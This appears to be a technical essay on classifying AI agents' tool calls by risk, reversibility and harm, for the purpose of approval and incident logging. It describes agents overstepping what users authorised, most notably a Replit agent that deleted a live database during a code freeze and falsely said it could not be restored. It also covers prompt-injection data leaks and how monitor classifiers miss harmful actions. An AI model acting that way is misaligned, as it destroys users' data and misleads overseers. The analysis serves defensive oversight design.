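This would solve the problem of coarse labels but not of trust, since the same server would supply the finer labels. The server's author would also have to work out what each set of arguments does, which is easy for `manage_files` and much harder for an arbitrary database query.

A tool's name may not identify it uniquely, because names need only be unique within a server. Two servers can both offer a tool called `search`, and the servers' own names may also clash, according to the specification. The company should store each label under the tool's name and an identifier that the company has assigned to the server.

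### Programs that read the arguments

A program can tell many harmless and destructive queries apart by looking for deletion commands in their text. *AgentTrust* includes a labeller of this kind and defines an action as a record with seven fields. For the running example, the record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type | FILE_DELETE |
| Tool | `delete_folder` |
| Description | "Delete an old client folder" |
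| Parameters | The path of "Clients 2019 old" |
| Raw payload | The text of the call |
| Session (optional) | A code for the worker's current session |
| Time | When the agent proposed the call |

An action's type is its category, and the other fields hold the context and the evidence for that category. For a database query or a typed command, most of the useful evidence is in the raw payload.

The program checks the record against 42 text patterns and 170 rules, which takes a few milliseconds. It then allows the action, warns about it, blocks it or sends it for review. If the program can interpret a command in several ways, it uses the most dangerous one.

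In 300 test scenarios, the program chose the expected response 95.0% of the time but the expected level of risk only 73.7% of the time, so in at least 64 scenarios it chose the right response but the wrong level of risk. This error makes no difference to a user whose dangerous call the program stopped, but it matters if another rule or a monthly summary relies on the level of risk. The program also chose the expected response in 96.7% of another 630 scenarios, but the developer had already patched the rules by then, so this result is weaker evidence of how the program would handle new cases.

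A fixed program can mislabel an action when nobody has written a pattern that fits it. It can also match the right pattern and still lack information it needs. For example, the path of the folder "Clients 2019 old" doesn't show whether the worker wanted it deleted.

### Risk that depends on the rest of the session

Suppose the worker's agent reads some client contracts, opens a supplier's web page and then e-mails an outside address. Each call looks ordinary on its own, but somebody may have planted instructions in the web page. If the agent followed them, the e-mail may contain the contracts.

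The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A tool's author can't label this risk because users routinely combine tools from several servers. An e-mail search tool that is harmless in one session may therefore contribute to a leak in another.

Such attacks work more often against some agents than others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that the company Trajectory Labs ran in July. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review of their actions, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's equivalent.

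A client can track the risk with two flags for each session. It sets one when the agent reads private data and the other when the agent reads untrusted content. Once both are on, any call that could send data out needs approval. An e-mail that could go out without approval early in a session might therefore need it later. In the company's scheme, this would be a fifth facet, whose value comes from the session's history instead of the call.

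The flags are crude, because an agent that reads one contract and one web page will have to ask before every outside e-mail for the rest of the session. *AgentTrust* is more selective and looks for seven dangerous sequences of actions, but it may miss a sequence that isn't on its list. The proposal by staff of GitHub and OpenAI would label results as well as tools, down to single items in a list of search results. A client could then set the flag for private data only when a tool had returned some.

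### Models that read a written policy

A model can take into account what the user asked for when it labels an action, which a fixed pattern can't. This requires an extra model call for each action it reviews. Anthropic and OpenAI offer this kind of labelling in their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic made it the default on most of its paid plans in August 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how that system sorts calls. Reading and searching files needs no review. Neither does editing files inside the project, because the user can check the edits through version control. Most other calls go to a classifier, which is a model with a written policy. It makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, and takes a second, slower look at anything it flags. The policy has more than twenty rules for blocking actions, in four groups:

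- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security
- relying on code, credentials or services that the agent has no basis to trust
- bypassing review or affecting other people's work

The classifier checks these rules, then a list of exceptions, and then whether the user authorised the action.

Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, checks only calls that would otherwise need a person's approval. Most of them need it because they would reach outside the sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, in which 720 needed review and the reviewer refused seven.

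OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists categories much like Anthropic's: sending private data to untrusted destinations, probing for credentials, weakening security in broad or lasting ways, and taking destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. Applying terms such as "untrusted" and "significant" takes judgement, which is the reason to use a model.

The hints that developers supply with their MCP server tools can cause a tool call to be sent to the Codex reviewer. A wrong hint could therefore keep a call from being reviewed at all, as well as mislead the reviewer.

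The two companies also give their models different evidence. Anthropic's classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's calls. Anthropic removes the agent's comments so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the results of earlier calls because an attacker may have planted text in them. When the classifier saw this material, it did worse on overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised. Without earlier results, however, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in one of them or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer sees earlier results and the agent's visible comments, and can look things up for itself. The two models might therefore label the same call differently even if their policies were identical.

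The companies have measured how many harmful actions their models miss:

| System | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic attacks through planted instructions | 0.7% |
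| Codex | A hard set of monitoring tests | 3.9% |

The tests are too different to rank the systems. The 17% figure is the most realistic, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

False alarms are rare in both systems. Claude Code's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls, and Codex's reviewer refused 0.9% of requests that users had approved. Claude Code's rate is this low because its classifier takes a second look. The quick judgement alone would have blocked 8.5% of those calls, but it would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions.

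In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. It makes sense to record the action's category separately from the judgement about consent, so that anyone reading the log can tell which one was wrong. Anthropic has since removed consent from the decision for one category, so the classifier should now never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request.

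Some of OpenAI's misses may be disagreements over a definition. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering to the tests with planted instructions, the share of cases the reviewer caught fell from 99.3% to 90.2%. The reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it didn't consider them serious enough, and the researchers often agreed.

Actions seem especially hard to label when the request is vague. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test with 128 scenarios, in which auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the actions that overstepped the request and stopped 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Some of the actions never reached the classifier, but auto mode still missed 70.3% of those that should have reached it. The figures are second-hand and involve an older model, so they are weak evidence about current systems.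 They fit Anthropic's explanation, because the less a user specifies, the harder it is to judge what they agreed to.

Older models also had trouble applying general knowledge to particular cases. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models recognised over 98% of risks from an abstract description, but only 60% to 88% from the record of an agent's steps. All the cases were risky, so a model that always answered "risky" would have scored 100%.

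### People

A person labeling an action can use knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the fact that a client from 2019 is about to return, but labeling takes attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, but Anthropic suspected that many people approve them by reflex.

In one test, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in which one of their prompts had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts.

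The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. People did much better in Yan's experiment, where those who decided on each action refused most of the prompts outside their task. The share that people catch varies a lot between settings. The decline over a session is more useful for designing the categories, because if "ask" covers many harmless actions, people will probably get worse at spotting the dangerous ones.

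People do look more closely at some decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. The company may therefore get closer review from its staff if it asks them to make a few larger decisions, such as how to label a new tool or which folders nobody may delete.

### Stale and missing labels

A stored label describes a tool as it was when somebody labelled it. Suppose the drive's provider changes `delete_folder` to bypass the recycle bin. The tool's name, description and hints can all stay the same, but the company's label, "the user alone can undo this", is now false.

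The protocol only partly helps clients track changes to a server's tools. A server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed clients when its list of tools changes, but the specification doesn't require it to. The notice doesn't include the changes, so the client has to fetch the new list and compare it with the old one.

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* makes this comparison with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from a tool's description and input format. If either changes, so does the fingerprint. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif proposes that tool authors sign their definitions and that clients check them against a stored copy. Neither method would catch the change to `delete_folder`, because its definition is still the same. To catch it, the company would have to delete a dummy folder from time to time and check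 whether it ends up in the recycle bin.

Fingerprints also change when an author corrects a spelling mistake. The company could tie each label to a fingerprint and, when a tool's fingerprint changes, treat the tool as unlabelled until somebody confirms or replaces the old label. Confirming the label after a spelling correction should take a few seconds.

The protocol's defaults assume the worst of an unlabelled tool, which is safer but produces many prompts. The company can reduce the number of prompts by labelling new tools before giving them to an agent. *AgentTrust* is similarly cautious about its own failures. If its program crashes or can't reach its optional model, it sends the action for review and reports low confidence.

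The log should still distinguish unlabelled actions from destructive ones, even if both lead to a prompt. The protocol makes this possible because a blank hint and a "yes" are different values. If the client records both as "destructive", the manager will see a jump in destructive actions whenever the company connects a new server without hints, and nobody will be able to tell from the log which tools still need a label.

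## Classifying actions by whether they can be undone

One of the company's four facets records whether the user can undo an action alone, only with someone's help, or not at all. These values can be hard to apply. For example, if the agent e-mails a client the wrong price list and then sends a correction, it is unclear whether it has undone the first e-mail. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turn this facet into five defined classes with a program to assign them, and test whether the promised undo works.

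### Five classes

| Class | Name | Criterion | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | A record of the earlier state exists, the actor can write it back, and nobody outside the actor's control has observed the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
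| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; the class also covers changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys something for good, or has another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act autonomously |

A person can still authorise an R4 action. The program's default settings are simpler than the suggested policies. It prompts for approval of R2 to R4 actions and leaves R0 and R1 to the client's existing rules.

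To count as R1, the deletion of "Clients 2019 old" must meet three requirements. First, a complete record of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call. The recycle bin provides this for thirty days. Second, the actor must already be able to write that state back without anyone's help, which the worker can do. If only the IT department could restore the folder, the deletion would be R3. Third, no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the change. If the company's outside bookkeeper has noticed that the folder is gone and told the tax office that the records no longer exist, restoring the folder won't retract that statement.

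Because of the third requirement, any call meant to deliver content to outsiders is R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Waghmare and Sufi make an exception for incidental notifications, so if moving a meeting also automatically notifies the guests, the class depends only on whether the agent can move the meeting back. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance. A labeller who counts every notice as a disclosure will put many more actions in R4.

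### Restoring and compensating

The line between R1 and R2 comes from database research. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones so that other users could work in between. If the sequence fails partway, the system runs compensating transactions to amend what it has already done. Restoring brings back the earlier state, while compensating produces a different state that somebody accepts as good enough. *Atomix* (2026) describes a trip booking with a flight hold the agent can refund, a hotel room it can cancel for a fee, and a confirmation e-mail it can't take back.

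Undoing an action may leave a tiny difference from the original state. When Waghmare and Sufi created a database table with automatically numbered rows and then deleted it, the database kept an empty internal table for the numbering. Most people would accept that, although the database wasn't restored exactly.

Since R2 depends on what somebody will accept, schemes can disagree about the same action. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. They class a sent e-mail as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi would make it R4. If a company lets compensable actions run within a budget, an e-mail with the wrong price list goes out under the first scheme and waits for approval under the second. Zhai and colleagues study how an agent can adapt when the user changes the request halfway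 through, and a correction may well be enough for that. R4 seems the better label for deciding whether the agent should ask first, because the client will have read the wrong prices even if a correction follows.

Compensation is also an action. It needs its own permissions and can fail, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. It can also do damage. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that pays an invoice, receives no confirmation and issues a refund to be safe. If the payment never went through, the refund is a new mistake. The R classes don't cover this case because they describe calls that succeed as requested.

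### From a tool's record to a class

The program first looks up the tool in a registry. Each record gives a base class, chosen for the tool's broadest effect. The record may contain ordered rules that can lower the class based on the call's arguments. The program applies the first rule that matches, and keeps the base class if none does or if an argument is missing. When a call has several effects, the program assigns the highest class.

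A lowering rule has to describe a narrow form known to be safe, such as an edit in preview mode. The absence of dangerous words isn't enough, because even a query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, can call a function that changes something.

When a tool has no record, the program can use the tool author's hints if the company trusts the server. Otherwise, the program classifies the call as R4.

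A company can add local exceptions, each with a written reason. It can raise the class of any action, and lower the class of any action except a disclosure. To lower an action to R1 by saving a copy first, it must state what it saves, how to restore it and how long it keeps the copy. The original class applies unless the copy is confirmed before the call. The program checks only the declaration and the confirmation, so the company is responsible for making the copy and ensuring that it's complete.

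Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks of the rules, and the program assigned the expected class every time. They derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the checks show that the program follows the rules, but not whether the rules are right.

### Labels for 536 tools

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers. It puts 333 of them in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. These are draft labels, which Waghmare and Sufi wrote and audited with the help of AI.

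They compared the drafts with the classes that the protocol's hints would produce. A read-only tool becomes R0, and any other open-world tool becomes R4. The remaining tools become R3 if destructive and R1 if not. Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 118 (24.5%) got a different class. No combination of hints leads to R2, so all 13 comparable R2 tools were among the 118. Using the hints would change whether the program asks for approval for 61 tools, adding a prompt for 41 and removing one for 20. The hints mark ten of those 20 as read-only, but the registry puts them in R4. Nobody has established which label is right in each case.

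Sufi then reviewed 150 of the draft labels, including every R1 and R2 label in the registry. He held back two for lack of evidence and rated the other 148:

| Draft class | Rated | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 148 | 75 | 67 | 6 |

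The overall match was 75 in 148. Labels at the two ends of the scale mostly matched, but almost no R1 labels did. This is a problem because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking first. Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences to assumptions about who might observe a change, who can carry out the recovery, and whether to count possible failures. The first two correspond directly to requirements for R1.

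The review is a weak test of the labels. Sufi is a coauthor, and he approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. Waghmare and Sufi therefore report no kappa, the usual measure of agreement between independent labellers. At least one of the AI's proposals was wrong because it didn't account for a browser search tool's ability to write its output to a file.

### Replaying recorded runs

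To see how the classes would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two public benchmarks. Of these runs, 949 contained hostile instructions planted for the agent to find. The attack reached its goal in 47 of them, and in 29 of those the researchers could tie the attack to a particular action. They counted how many of these 29 actions each policy would have held for approval. In the other 1,209 runs, which were benign, they counted approval points, the calls at which the policy would have required a person's approval.

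| Policy | Attack actions held (of 29) | Approval points in benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Same comparison, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard works like the session flags described earlier but needs only one flag. Once the agent has read data, any call that could send data out becomes R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. This includes fetching a web page, because an agent can put data into the address it requests. The classes hold the 11 extra attack actions only because they treat web reading this way. Otherwise, they would hold 18, the same number as the rule about writes, and approval requests would be only four times less frequent than under that rule.

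So the gain comes from tracking how data might leave, and a simple read/write rule with the same check on web visits would presumably have caught the same 11. The classes also didn't usefully reduce the number of prompts. Saving copies barely helped, because only 15 of 59 recorded file additions met the conditions for it. The replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, since every run continues as recorded.

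### A commit, a table and a browser tab

In the most informative experiments, Waghmare and Sufi carried out an action, tried to undo it and compared the result with the starting state. They used small artificial files and databases chosen to test particular claims, so the results can't show how often recovery fails in general.

Git is a program that keeps the history of a set of files. A commit adds the current version to that history, and the registry labels it R1 because a command called soft reset can remove the latest commit. This worked perfectly in ordinary cases. The researchers then had the agent commit during a pending merge, when Git is partway through combining two lines of work. The soft reset restored the files and the history, but not the markers showing that a merge was in progress. A programmer who then committed again would get an ordinary commit, with no record that the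 second line of work had been merged.

The same command had a worse effect after a colleague added a commit, because "Take off the latest commit" then removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place.

In a subtler case, the agent created a database table, somebody else added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's action by dropping (deleting) the table. This also deleted the other person's row. A check that compares the database before and after would still report success, because the database matched its starting state exactly.

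Restoring a saved copy of an ordinary file can erase later work in the same way. When a colleague had edited a different paragraph after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's edit in all four test files. A procedure that merged the versions removed only the agent's change. If the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. An undo therefore has to remove the mistake and keep what others have done since, and a saved copy is enough only for the first.

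The third case was closing a browser tab that contained an unsaved draft. Waghmare and Sufi reopened the tab with the browser's own command and looked for the text:

| Where the draft was | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Recovered | Recovered | Lost |
| Plain text box, page saves every keystroke locally | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Editor with formatting, not saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

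The researchers controlled Safari differently from the other two browsers, so the browser may not explain the whole difference. But closing a tab ranges from harmless to destructive depending on how the page is built, so neither the registry's R3 label nor Sufi's R4 rating is right for every tab.

### "Reversible" describes an action in its circumstances

*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021), a paper on automated planning, defines an action as uniformly reversible if one fixed sequence of steps undoes it, regardless of the state in which the agent took it. The soft reset fails this test because it restores everything after an ordinary commit but loses the markers after a merge.

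Overwriting fails it for a more basic reason, which is that the old value is lost. If an agent sets a price to zero, the result is the same whether the old price was 5 or 7, so no fixed sequence of actions can restore the right number in both cases. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) uses this as a quick test. If an action's preconditions don't fix the earlier value of something it changes, no single procedure is guaranteed to reverse the action from every state. This is why the first requirement for R1 is a record. *CoAgent* (2026) builds the record into each tool, which has one part that saves whatever the undo will need, a second that makes the change and a third that reverses it. Before a database is deleted, for example, the first part copies its structure and rows. Tools that send external mail or make payments have no third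 part, so the system marks them as unrecoverable.

The cost of an undo also depends on circumstances. In an example by Canonaco and colleagues, an agent places an order and then wants the item back in the cart. Before shipping, it cancels the order, finds the item and adds it again. Each step costs 1, for a total of 3. After shipping, it has to return the item instead of cancelling the order, which costs 10 and brings the total to 12. The total can go higher still, because the item may sell out each time the agent tries to add it, and the agent then has to search again.

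Rules therefore need to state the conditions under which an action belongs to a class. For example, "a commit is R1 if no merge is pending and nobody has committed since" is more accurate than "a commit is R1", which is false as a general rule. The program can check the first condition before the call, but it can check the second only when undoing the commit.

### Searching for an undo at run time

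A program can also look for a way back each time the agent proposes a call, instead of looking up a class. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, do this with a hand-written list of how each tool's effects relate to other tools. There are five relations, each with a score:

| What the list states about the tool | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | The list author's confidence, up to 1 |
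| It can reverse its own effect while a stated condition holds | The confidence, or 0 if the condition fails |
| Another tool compensates for it at some loss | Confidence × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up for good | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system, such as a message | 0 |

Before each call that would change something, POLAR reads the current state from the database and searches the list for a sequence of steps that would undo the call. The sequence's score is the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or the score is under 0.80. For example, a compensation with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855 and passes. With a loss of 0.20, it would score 0.76, and POLAR would refuse the call.

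Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. POLAR improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. It helped four of the six models on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the shop tasks, five of the six did worse, one of them by 0.24. POLAR most often blocked that model's calls to return a delivered order, stopping them 150 times. Returning an order has an outside effect and therefore scores zero, but customers often ask for it.

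It isn't clear that the search helps. In one test, Kang and colleagues limited POLAR to exact inverses. The airline has none, so POLAR refused nearly every change, and the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak model may do better on these tasks when something stops it from changing bookings. The score also doesn't measure prevented harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026) discusses benchmarks for agents' actions, but none of them scores whether an action left behind what someone would need to undo it.

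Unlike a fixed class, POLAR can check a condition such as "no merge is pending" against the actual state. But both methods rely on what a person has written about each tool, and POLAR never runs the undo it finds. The soft reset looked like a complete undo until Waghmare and Sufi ran it. A company that relies on either method should test each undo on a copy that includes a later change by a colleague.

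### Reversible actions can still be serious

The cost of reversing an action is different from the harm it does before it is reversed, so an action's class, from R0 to R4, doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be. Canonaco and colleagues come close to equating the two when they suggest treating an action as "lower consequence" if the agent can certainly reverse it at a small cost. Suppose a pharmacy's agent cancels a delivery of insulin by mistake and reorders it the next day for a known express fee. The cost of reversal makes the cancellation R2, but the patient has still gone a day without insulin.

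The harm may also fall on someone not included in the calculation. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws. The withdrawal costs the agent's owner almost nothing, but a supplier who has already bought materials must bear that expense.

Conversely, a thank-you note to a client is R4 because the agent can't unsend it, even though hardly anything could go wrong with it. A company that applied the suggested policy literally would need a person to approve every thank-you note, just as POLAR blocked the shop's returns.

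R3 already mixes the two ideas. It includes any change to access rights, even one the user could quickly reverse, presumably because of what someone might do with the access before the change is reversed. Waghmare and Sufi list this as a limitation. The clause is unnecessary in the company's faceted scheme, because "permissions" is a value of the object facet and a rule can cover every change to permissions, however easy it is to reverse.

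## Keeping categories of harm separate from categories of action

The pharmacy's cancelled delivery did harm because the patient had no insulin left. If the patient had had a week's supply at home, the same call by the agent would have done no harm. The checking program can check which order the agent wants to cancel, but not how much insulin the patient has. A labeller can therefore categorise an action before it happens, but whether it does harm depends on the circumstances, and people often learn of the harm only afterwards.

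Safety engineers distinguish between hazards, harms and risks. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) follows the OECD in calling a potential source of harm a hazard. It uses "risk" for the combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. Cancelling a medicine order is a hazard, a patient's day without insulin is a harm, and the risk depends partly on how many patients are that close to running out.

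One kind of action can lead to many harms, and one kind of harm can follow from many actions:

| Action | No harm | Financial loss | Harm to health | Loss of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a record | A duplicate contact | The only copy of an unpaid invoice | A patient's allergy note | A flag that keeps an address secret |
| Send an e-mail | A thank-you note | The wrong price list | The wrong dose | Contracts sent to the wrong client |
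| Change a permission | Access for a new colleague | Payment rights for a fraudster | A nurse locked out of patient records | Public access to client files |

A rule such as "ask before deleting a record" has to use categories of action, because the program must decide whether to ask before it makes the call. Categories of harm are needed for rules such as "report any harm to health", where the duty to report depends on what happened.

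Suppose the company instead keeps a single list with the categories "deletion", "outside message", "financial loss" and "privacy breach". On Monday an agent deletes the only copy of an unpaid invoice, and the log records a deletion. On Friday the bookkeeper notices that the invoice is missing. The labeller can leave the event under "deletion", so that the company undercounts its financial losses, or move it to "financial loss", so that the company undercounts its deletions. A rule to "ask before any financial loss" wouldn't have helped, because the program could not reliably predict that this deletion would cost money.

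*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes the same fault in published lists, such as catalogues that put "dataset bias" next to "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity". Discriminatory outcomes are a harm, dataset bias is a mechanism that produces the harm, and lack of team diversity is a cause. An auditor measures the harm, tests the mechanisms and recommends changes to the causes, so with a flat list the auditor has to work out which of the three each entry is.

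Scores can also mix harms with actions. Liu and colleagues score agents on twelve dimensions, including "action authority", which is what the agent may do, and "blast radius", which is the scale of potential harm. A high score on either puts an agent in the top risk tier, so the tier alone doesn't show whether to limit the agent's actions or to check what it publishes.

The company can still link the two lists by noting the likely harms next to each category of action, as long as it marks them as predictions and records actual harms in a separate field. The MIT AI Risk Initiative does something similar on a larger scale. It has one dataset of predicted risks, another of reported incidents that includes the type and severity of harm, and an interactive tool that connects them.

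### How four lists divide up harm

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, based its taxonomy on audits of more than fifty systems. MIT's *AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts 1,725 risks taken from other people's lists in 74 documents. MLCommons, an industry consortium, wrote a list of hazards for testing chatbots. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published by the software security non-profit OWASP, illustrates its list of risks for agents with real incidents.

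| List | Principle of division | Size | Treatment of agents | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eticas | What can go wrong, with one entry per test method | 10 categories, 21 sub-groups, 70 subcategories | A category of their own | 3.0.0 in July 2026 |
| MIT | Causes in one scheme, effects in another | 3 causal factors; 7 domains with 24 subdomains | A subdomain for multi-agent risks | Four, from August 2024 to December 2025 |
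| MLCommons | What a chatbot's answer contains or encourages | 12 hazards in 3 groups | None; MLCommons tests agents separately | 0.5, 1.0 and 1.1 |
| OWASP | How an attack or failure comes about | 10 categories | The whole list | First published in December 2025 |

Eticas splits a subcategory if auditors would need two methods to assess it, and merges two subcategories if auditors would always test them together. It records the mechanisms in a separate field. "Sensitive information leakage", for example, has four mechanisms: the model may reveal data that somebody typed in earlier, data it memorised in training, another customer's data, or the operator's hidden instructions.

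The top-level categories are less consistent. "Privacy and Confidentiality" is a kind of harm, "Agentic AI" is a kind of system, and "Governance" consists largely of causes. If an agent emails contracts to the wrong client, the incident seems to fit both of the first two categories.

MIT's scheme for causes is faceted, with separate factors for whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk occurred before or after deployment. Each factor has an "other" value, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The scheme for effects allows a risk to belong to several domains. Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, but they acknowledge that many risks come from the interaction between the two. This is common with agents, as when a user says "clean up the drive" and the agent does more than the user intended.

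The MLCommons list classifies text. Under it, a chatbot's answer may describe violent crime but not enable, encourage or endorse it. Sexual content and specialised advice are "contextual" hazards, which a tester can leave out if they are harmless in the product. The benchmark evaluates one question and one answer at a time, and Ghosh and colleagues state that they didn't develop the taxonomy for assessing the risk of actual harm. An agent could delete a company's records and describe the deletion politely, and its text would fall under none of the twelve hazards.

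MLCommons is developing a different kind of test for agents. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing whether agents follow principles such as staying within the assigned task and getting explicit consent before significant or irreversible actions. The tests for each principle look for both hazards and failure modes, which are the ways bad things might come about. This suits a buyer who wants to know how an agent behaves, because asking for consent can prevent many different harms, but it doesn't provide categories of harm for an incident log. It was also mostly a plan in December 2025, when McGregor and colleagues knew of no benchmark for consent.

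OWASP's categories, such as tool misuse, memory poisoning and cascading failures, are closer to Eticas's mechanisms than to harms. A security team trying to block attacks needs categories of this kind, but anyone counting how often agents destroy data will have to collect the cases from several of them.

MIT's list grows as the researchers find more sources. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that it grew from about 770 risks in 43 frameworks to over 1,700 after three updates. MLCommons has changed its categories less. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024) listed 13 hazards, with tests for seven of them. Version 1.0 had 12, and MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* also lists 12 for version 1.1.

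Eticas tries out new categories before publishing them. It added "Agentic AI" for internal use in version 1.1 and made it public in version 1.2, after pilot tests. It also keeps old identifiers working. By version 3.0.0 it had broadened `pii-leakage`, which covered personal data, into `sensitive-information-leakage`, which also covers business secrets. The old identifier now redirects to the new one, so a company that follows the redirect may record more leaks even if its agents leak no more than before.

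### What the law counts as an incident

A company can choose its own categories of harm, but legislators choose the ones that determine whether it must report an event to the authorities.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
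- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition depends on outcomes, whatever action led to them. A deletion and an e-mail count equally if each puts somebody in hospital.

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable ("frontier") models, also defines a "critical safety incident" in four parts, three of which require actual harm. These are tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

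The fourth part covers conduct. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition therefore mixes harms and actions, but this causes no problem here because any one of the four parts triggers the duty, so nobody has to assign an event to exactly one. Legislators also have good reason to want a warning before anybody is hurt.

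The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "safety incident" to include any known "critical harm", which meant certain kinds of harm involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The term also covered several kinds of event that had not caused such harm but gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of it. One of these was a frontier model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested. Later amendments replaced the term with "critical safety incident" and brought the definition close to California's.

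### One deleted database

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, forbidding the agent to change anything, but it deleted the app's live production database. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* counts the incident among those behind OWASP's list. By Lemkin's account, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and the agent told him that he couldn't restore it, but he tried and succeeded.

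None of the three laws' reporting duties applied at the time. They might not have covered Replit anyway, so the table shows only whether the event fits each definition. OWASP chose its own category for the event, and the other classifications follow from the definitions.

| Scheme | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Eticas | Agentic AI, under "autonomous actions and tool use" | The agent took an unwanted action through a tool |
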